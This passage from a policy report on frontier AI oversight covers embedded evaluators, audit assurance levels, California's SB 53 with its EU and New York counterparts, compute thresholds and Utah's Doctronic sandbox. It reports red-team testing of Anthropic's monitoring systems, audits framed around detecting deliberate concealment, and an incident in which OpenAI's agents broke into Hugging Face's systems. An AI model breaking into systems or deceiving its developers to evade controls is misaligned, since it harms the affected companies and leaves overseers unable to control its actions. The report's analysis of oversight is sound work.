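The best reply to Karpf is that a law needs people who know how to carry it out, and few people have assessed a frontier developer from the inside. Evaluators are now learning which records matter, how long a review takes and what companies refuse to show. Legislators could use Transluce's list of refused requests to identify which kinds of access a statute has to compel. Transluce will also describe its working conditions according to a common standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can compare them with the conditions at other companies. Evaluators can also find flaws before any law exists. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has also had METR test its monitors, and has preliminarily agreed to another assessment, according to Mowshowitz.

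Banking history offers some support for starting supervision without a law. When the country had no central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through their clearing house. If rumors spread about a member, the clearing house inspected it and published the findings, and it could suspend or expel a bank that failed the inspection. Government later took over the job by statute. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that supervision can start with a contract but that only law makes it last. However, the clearing house could hurt a bank badly by expelling it, and METR has no such power over Anthropic.

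Outside evaluators can put pressure on a company by publishing their disagreements with it. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic two weeks before the company's shares began trading, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had crossed the research threshold. The timing doesn't show that METR caused the announcement, but a company about to sell shares has good reason to avoid being caught in a misleading statement.

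This pressure works best on a company that cares about its reputation and wants to keep its evaluators. A company that resents a harsh report can praise the evaluator in public and let the agreement lapse. Evaluators know this and may soften their criticism, unprompted, to protect their access. Legislators could also mistake voluntary disclosures for a sign that somebody is handling the problem, as Rosenbacke and colleagues expect markets to do. Amodei has asked for a law that would put evaluators inside every frontier developer, which is some evidence that Anthropic does not see its own arrangement as a substitute for legislation.

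### How much assurance the pilots can give

An AI audit can be anything from a short test of one chatbot to years of unrestricted inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish audits by how confident the auditor can be and what kinds of error remain possible.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
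|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months with one system, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with logs, safety documents, decision records and interviews across the company | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and long-running concealment |
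| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

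Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January they did not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible yet. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the work well but would gain from more demand for audits.

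The levels are meant to prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from an accurate finding about one part of it. An auditor might find that a company's main chatbot is well controlled but miss an internal model with far broader permissions. Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system, and a company with a secure public product may protect its model weights poorly.

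By this standard, Transluce's six-week pilot is close to AAL-1, although it includes some AAL-2 material, such as safety cases (a company's structured arguments that a model is safe enough). Apollo will have four months and can study training data and successive versions of a model, so its work on subversion may reach the depth of AAL-2. But an AAL-2 audit also covers the wider company, through records of its decisions and interviews with staff in security, policy and product teams. OpenAI's four pilots do not amount to such an audit, because each covers a selected part of the company and nobody is responsible for judging the whole.

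METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, though its ongoing presence is a feature of AAL-3. It falls well short of AAL-3 overall, because that level requires authority to examine any system or decision, not just access similar to that of one internal team. Under AAL-3, an oversight body must also receive the unredacted reports and be able to inspect the audit itself. Funding must come from someone other than the audited company, which rules out Anthropic's deal with Accenture.

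An AAL describes only the auditor's confidence. METR may have seen enough at Anthropic for moderate assurance, but someone who reads the redacted report sees only part of the evidence and has to trust METR about the rest. AALs would still be useful for the White House Accord. Its signers each promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 but didn't agree on how thorough the audit must be, so a company could keep its promise with a few weeks of testing on one model.

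### Who can stop a release

Even at AAL-4, auditors can detect and report a violation but not stop it, and Brundage and colleagues expect that enforcement would probably need government. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask each company who inside it can stop the training or release of a model, rather than only recommend a delay, and what an outsider who disagrees can do. A proper answer would name a person, give a date and a number that others can measure, and point to a stop that somebody has used or tested. They regard an untested power to stop as only a claim.

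One proposed contract would give an independent supervisor the power to block training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. All participating developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisor. The power would take effect only once enough of them had signed, so that no company would have to stop alone while its rivals carried on. Three of the proposal's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The authors also admit that the plan's main weakness is that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. A supervisor could also wrongly hold up a safe and useful model.

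At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead with a model. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report, so an evaluator's warning can at least reach people with the power to act on it. But these people belong to the company that wants to release the model, and the public may never learn what they decided or why.

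As of October, Rosenbacke and colleagues had found no frontier developer that described anyone outside the company as having the power to stop anything. If METR's six evaluators concluded that Anthropic's next model was too dangerous to release and Amodei disagreed, the evaluators could publish their conclusion, perhaps without most of the evidence for it, but Anthropic could still release the model the same day.

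## California's duty to publish safety frameworks

If Anthropic departs from its own safety framework, METR can tell the public but cannot punish the company. California has been able to do so since January 1, 2026, under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report certain dangers to the state. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to turn "years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability." Companies still decide most of what their frameworks promise, so the act is a good test of how much a legal duty adds to a rule a company wrote for itself.

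### Whom the act covers and what it requires

The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that can serve as the basis for many products) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a "large" frontier developer is one whose gross revenues, combined with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

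These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. According to the National Law Review, a single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Harm to one person, such as a suicidal teenager, falls under other laws.

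A large developer's framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and manages risks from its own use of its models. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses, and large developers must summarize their risk assessments and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Companies may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version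 for five years.

Other information goes only to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger, according to the California Assembly's (2025) analysis of the final bill. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley exempts both the incident reports and the summaries from California's public records law. From January 2027, the public will get an annual report on incidents, but only in anonymized and aggregated form, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

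The act also protects some employees who report dangers. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and brief directors and officers on the reports at least quarterly, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A large developer that breaks the rules, including by not following its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

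### What California took from the companies

California first considered a stricter approach. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom then asked a group of researchers for advice. Their 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their safety practices and outsiders can check them. Wiener added these ideas to SB 53 in July 2025, and his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the report.

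The duty to publish a framework grew out of company practice. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish their own. The act's transparency reports resemble the system cards that developers were already publishing. The 2023 White House commitments included a promise to report on significant new models, and the act adds a deadline. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report, nobody could overrule the company's view that its commitment did not cover experimental releases. The attorney general could now challenge such a delay, but the act exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a company might argue that an experimental release qualifies.

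The act went beyond what companies had promised by requiring incident reports to a government office and regular summaries of internal risk, giving employees legal protection, and banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The California Report drew on examples from other industries for such measures. For example, it described how tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about the dangers of smoking from the public.

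Legislators narrowed the bill to answer opponents' concerns. According to a California Assembly analysis, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the act covers. Another Assembly analysis noted that the narrowed bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

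This resembles what Frazier and Ball asked for, since companies try out the rules and report to the state while legislators learn what works. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 on similar grounds. Legislating too soon may entrench bad rules, and waiting may leave people exposed, so the act is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Ball, who advised on the report, now works for OpenAI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to it and also co-led the California Report, now works for Anthropic. Few people know this field well, so the companies often end up employing those who advise on regulating them.

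### How the rules compare

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The governor and legislators agreed to bring its text close to California's. The European Union's AI Act already binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply, or show compliance in another way. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these regimes as they stood in January 2026.

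| | Voluntary practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies disclose | Whatever they choose, such as frameworks, system cards and Risk Reports | A framework, a report on each new frontier model, critical incidents and summaries of internal risk | Much the same, plus a registration with the state | A framework, a detailed report on each model and serious incidents |
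| To whom | The public or evaluators they have picked | The public, but incidents and internal risks only to the state | The public and the state, on a similar pattern | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary |
| Deadline for incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who may redact | The company, within any contract it has signed | The company, for listed reasons that it must explain | The company, for similar reasons | The company may shorten the public version, but the AI Office sees almost everything |
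| Who checks | Evaluators the company has invited | No regular checker, though the attorney general can sue | A new state office, but no independent auditor | The AI Office, and outside evaluators for many models |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the top European fine would be $1.5 billion, while a single Californian penalty would be $1 million, or 0.002 percent of revenue. California's attorney general might count many violations in one episode, but nobody knows yet how a court would count them. For large firms, the bad publicity from a lawsuit may matter more than the fine.

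SB 53 improves on voluntary practice most clearly in how it handles redactions. Anthropic could cut any non-public information from METR's November assessment, while the law requires a company to have one of its listed reasons. But a company could probably defend many of the same cuts as trade secrets. Even so, it must keep the full text, and California's attorney general could later seek it.

Frazier complains that states copy untested model legislation, and New York's revised law and Illinois's frontier law both fit that description. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Similar laws cost companies less to comply with, which addresses another of Frazier's complaints, but they also leave researchers little to compare. Even the different deadlines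 for reporting incidents may not produce useful data, because a company that has to tell New York within 72 hours has little reason to wait another twelve days before telling California.

### What the frameworks promise

The effect of a law that requires companies to keep their promises depends largely on what they have promised. Just before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, it gives the relevant quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

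Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the business-software developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling," the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. That score was 54 percent, three times the median, so a company could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

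The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The peer ceiling there was 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Most companies did not describe an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Companies wrote that they would avoid "severe" harm or keep risk "acceptable" without saying how to measure either.

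Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, so these percentages don't measure safety, and the scoring required judgement. It may also be unfair to expect AI developers to be as precise as nuclear engineers, who have had decades to learn which numbers matter. The researchers acknowledge this, but still conclude that the frameworks are more useful for companies' own planning than for outsiders trying to hold those companies to account.

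Because California's act holds developers to frameworks they write themselves, it gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to pause if its model succeeds at more than 20 percent of a set of cyberattacks, and another promises to "consider pausing, as appropriate." If both models reach 60 percent and both companies carry on, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The act would penalize that company even though it made the better promise.

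Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Two months later, it dropped its promise to pause, which was not in the framework it had written for California. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping the promise, but the separation made it less likely that the state could have enforced it.

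The act helps with one problem the study found. Several companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, so outsiders could not tell whether the changes were sensible corrections or retreats. A large developer now has to publish its reasons for any material change. The act doesn't require the reasons to be good, but journalists and legislators can at least quote them.

The European Code is more demanding because it specifies many of the steps a framework must contain, including how a company should decide what risk is acceptable. This makes it harder for a company to comply by publishing a vague document. Ball's objection also applies to the Code, since its drafters had to choose those steps before anyone knew which would work. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

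### Models that never leave the company

California was unusual in covering internal deployment at all. A developer's own staff often get a new model months before customers do, and may use a version with fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper point out that companies keep "helpful-only" models for research, and that these models comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which no customer's chatbot can do. Users, journalists and rivals would soon notice a public model behaving badly, but they can't see an internal one.

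Kwon and Casper identify three kinds of gap in the laws, one of which is unclear scope. Under SB 53, a developer is expected to review its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" within the company, but the law does not define the word. Ten researchers who run a model day and night might use more computing power than a thousand who ask it occasional questions, and the company can decide which of these counts as extensive. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but it is unclear whether this includes an AI system that helps design its successor, which is both a research tool and part of a business.

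The rules also treat a model as a finished product, even though internal systems change constantly. A company that updates an internal model every week will go through about thirteen versions between quarterly summaries. Neither California nor New York specifies which changes require a new disclosure in the meantime. In Europe, a developer must reassess a model after a "material" change but decides for itself which changes are material.

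The third gap is that regulators learn only what the company tells them. California receives a summary of the company's conclusions but not the test results behind them, and no inspector visits to compare the two. Unlike New York, California does not require developers to register. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site. American drug regulators also see detailed results before a drug goes on sale.

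The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* generally favors light regulation and considers the act's narrow scope a strength, but it raises the opposite concern about the summaries, that companies will file one every quarter even if nothing has changed. It warns that the duty could become a formality unless state officials analyze the summaries and share what they learn. The two criticisms are compatible, because a short summary on a fixed schedule can be a burden in a quiet quarter and far too little when a company hands its research over to AI agents.

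In September 2026 Anthropic voluntarily published the kind of information that the state's summaries keep from the public. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic wrote that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." The company went further than the law requires, as Frazier would expect. But Anthropic chose the measures and could stop publishing them at any time, and no rival has to publish comparable figures.

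### The first accusation and the first big incident

SB 53 faced its first public dispute within weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *Fortune* reported that month that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking the act. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, and said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it did not think this model could.

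Whoever is right, the dispute shows why vague frameworks are hard to enforce. OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence and then relied on its ambiguity. A court could decide what the sentence means, but The Midas Project cannot sue because only the attorney general can. Its complaint does not appear to have led to a penalty. Still, the act meant that OpenAI had to argue that it had complied, whereas before 2026 a company accused of ignoring its framework could say that the framework was voluntary.

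In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the act contains "no systematic way to verify compliance." It expects the attorney general to rely on news reports, tips from employees and his own suspicions. Tips may be rarer than the act's supporters hoped. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments limited the act's whistleblower protections to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers a hidden danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of the law.

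The larger test came in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that Wiener called this a mistake. The break-in fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic, which for property means more than a billion dollars in damage. A model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and the deception shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. So a developer could lose control of hundreds of agents inside another company's systems and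 have no duty to report it.

EU law did better in this case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) finds that the break-in was reportable under European law, but warns that future incidents may not be. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticizes state laws for making developers report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. Airlines have to preserve flight recorders after a crash. If an AI company deletes an agent's logs, it may destroy the only record of why the agent acted as it did.

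Public officials responded to the events of the summer by proposing much stricter rules. On November 18, California's Government Operations Agency published a review of the state's AI safety laws. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the review's recommendations. The review recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards, and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends requiring developers to report more kinds of incident and allowing the state to order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, now accused the federal government of letting "the fox … guard the henhouse."

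Legislators introduced several bills on December 7. One, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly supports it and thinks it will pass in a similar form. A second bill, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that companies may spend on AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. A third would impose an outright moratorium. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that lawmakers also want to station independent safety auditors inside frontier developers. The proposal, which came two months after Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, would make another voluntary practice mandatory.

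California therefore took less than a year to decide that its first attempt was too weak. Frazier argues that states rarely revisit their laws, but SB 53 has a built-in review, and the hack gave legislators a reason to reconsider it. They learned of the hack because OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it, which SB 53 did not require either company to do. The public has so far learned nothing from the act's own reports, since the first annual summary is not due until 2027.

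### Whether 10²⁶ operations still marks the frontier

Legislators based the threshold on computing operations because a company can calculate the number in advance. As a rule of thumb, the first stage of training takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 33 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) operations, or just under 10²⁶. When California passed the act, a computing threshold seemed a reasonable way to single out the most capable models.

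Computing power may no longer identify the most capable models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to pace AI development by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss and explains why neither loss nor computing power captures what a model can do.

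California's act counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. Anthropic's figure also includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from the company noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). If the figure covered only pretraining, Anthropic's models might exceed the threshold even though the figure is below it.

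Anthropic's count could still differ from the act's for models that build on earlier ones. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total of 9 × 10²⁵ is below the act's threshold. If the developer later adds another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training and sells the result as a new version, all the training counts under the act, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the new version is a frontier model. A company that counted only the new work would report 2 × 10²⁵. The clarification about post-training does not show which method Anthropic used.

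Both counts may leave out the computation done by other models. A developer can train a huge model, never release it, and use its answers to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. If the large model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the small one 2 × 10²⁵, the released model is at only a fifth of the threshold, though it owes much of its ability to a model well above it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on distillation, artificial training data and other methods that regulators often leave out of the total.

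Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between computing power and ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. If developers' methods also become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027. A fixed threshold would then cover only increasingly capable models.

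Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the act if it has trained at least one model above the threshold, but the duties to publish a transparency report and to report incidents apply to particular frontier models. In a reply to backslashN, another LessWrong user guessed that the Mythos and Fable models are probably above the threshold and that several Opus models are not. Anthropic also publishes system cards for its smaller models. If those models are under the threshold, the act has changed nothing for them, and Anthropic publishes the cards by choice.

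A lower threshold would cover more of these models but also many that are not at the frontier. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and its regulators can also designate models trained with less compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed California's. The paper also considers a relative threshold, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would capture a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. To apply it, regulators would have to know the size of the largest run, and Kaplan writes that outsiders have usually overestimated the compute used to train Claude.

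Anthropic would rather judge finished models by several measures, including their abilities, their capacity to evade monitoring and how much of the company's AI research they carry out. These measures would be closer to what legislators care about. But a developer could not know whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model, and the answer would probably often be disputed, given Anthropic's own trouble with its research threshold.

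The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Under the act, it must prefer definitions that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Kaplan's disclosure makes both harder. The department can only advise, because legislators removed the attorney general's power to change the definition, so any correction will need a new law.

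### Whether Washington will override the states

Courts are unlikely to strike down a disclosure law merely because it has effects outside California, but Congress could override it and has considered doing so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so SB 53 took effect the next month as planned.

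Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and override state and local laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it yet. It could conflict with some of California's new bills and might displace the parts of SB 53 that concern how companies develop their models.

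Three other proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The strictest, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan helped release the draft that would override state laws, but she also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would not. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes her revised bill as a federal floor that states could build on.

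A federal floor would suit Frazier's Texan better than California's law does, because she votes for members of Congress. It would also protect people in states that never pass their own law. But if Congress overrides state laws before setting a federal standard, it might replace SB 53 with something weaker, or with very little. Three years is a long time in AI, where Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half.

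## Utah's sandbox and Connecticut's private verifiers

California makes large developers publish their safety rules, but no state official regularly monitors how developers apply them. Utah and Connecticut have each chosen closer supervision. Utah runs a regulatory sandbox of the kind Frazier recommends, which excuses companies from some rules in return for data. Connecticut plans to approve private organizations that check AI models, and a company whose model passes will be able to show the result to a jury.

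### What Utah can offer a company

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office studies how people use AI, recommends changes to the law and negotiates regulatory mitigation agreements, which adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited time. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists its objectives as observing and learning, protecting the public, and fostering innovation. The agency that regulates the industry must also approve each mitigation agreement. The office's director, Zach Boyd, describes the result as a "temporary custom regulated environment" that lasts one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

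The office signed its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental wellness app for schools to offer teenagers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company has 30 days to correct the problem if the app has a conversation that only a licensed therapist may hold. Government Technology reports that the company must also have a procedure for referring severe cases to a trusted adult, and that it shares data with the state.

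In March 2025, less than four months after the ElizaChat agreement, Utah's legislature passed HB 452, which requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies may do with users' data. That was too soon for the legislature to have learned much from the pilot. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* reports that the office had been talking to health providers, mental health companies and startups since shortly after it opened. Those conversations probably influenced the law more than the pilot did.

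### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic, which runs an online health assistant, has the most closely watched agreement. Since January 2026 its AI has handled requests from Utah residents to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. It may approve another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a licensed provider has already prescribed, if the drug is on an agreed list. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew prescriptions for controlled substances.

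The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published the terms in a contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic argues that prescription renewals take up doctors' time and that patients who cannot get one promptly may stop taking their medicine. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county.

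Without the agreement, the state could treat software that authorizes a renewal as practicing medicine without a license. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take action over renewals that follow the agreed procedure. It promises the same to clinicians named on the renewals if they only relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. Doctronic's AI is also exempt from some duties of telehealth providers, such as keeping a medical record that the patient can obtain.

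Doctronic still has to obey privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws. Before the AI handles a request, it must tell users that they are dealing with AI, how Doctronic will use their data and how to complain to the state. The company may not sell users' data or use it for advertising, even with names removed. Patients keep every right to sue, but it is unclear how a suit would go. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for mistakes, and the health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility.

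Every month, Doctronic must tell the office how many renewals its AI approved and refused, how many of those decisions a physician reviewed and how often the physician agreed. It must include a random sample of cases, with personal details removed, and report every complaint or adverse health outcome it learns of. Within 30 days of the agreement's end, it must give the state a final account of any harm, lawsuits and complaints.

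The office can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason, which is more power than METR or any other embedded evaluator has over a frontier developer. Doctronic can also leave at any time, but would lose its protection. The agreement lasts twelve months and can be extended once by up to twelve more. Both sides signed in October 2025, more than two months before the first patient used the service.

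### What the first months of data show

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports. Its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and a clinician disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

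In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. These disputed recommendations do little harm in the pilot's first phase, because a licensed practitioner must authorize every request. The data matter most for deciding whether to relax that requirement, since a patient might then receive one of those 65 renewals before a physician reviewed it.

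It is hard to say whether 91 percent is good because the published results do not include how often two physicians would agree about the same renewals. If they agree 92 percent of the time, the AI is about as reliable as a second doctor, but if they agree 99 percent of the time, it is much worse. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review, and the sample was small. With only 100 recommendations, for example, the result would be consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 85 to 97 percent.

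The absence of serious incidents is also weaker evidence than it sounds. As a rule of thumb, if there are no serious incidents in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or one in 100 after 300 renewals. Clinicians were also checking every request, so the record so far reflects the safety of the AI and a clinician together.

The agreement was meant to test whether AI can make renewals easier without making them less safe. So far the state has data on part of the safety question and little on the benefits. The office and Doctronic agreed to collect the main safety figures first and leave most measures of benefit for later phases. The office has heard anecdotes about multilingual support and round-the-clock service, but it says it does not yet have "robust evidence on benefits." It could gather some by comparing how often Doctronic's patients and similar patients elsewhere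 in Utah run out of medicine.

Utah's legislature meets for 45 days at the start of each year. The pilot's five-month results came out about two months after the 2026 session ended, so legislators can't act on the pilot in a regular session until January 2027.

### The doctors who learned of it afterwards

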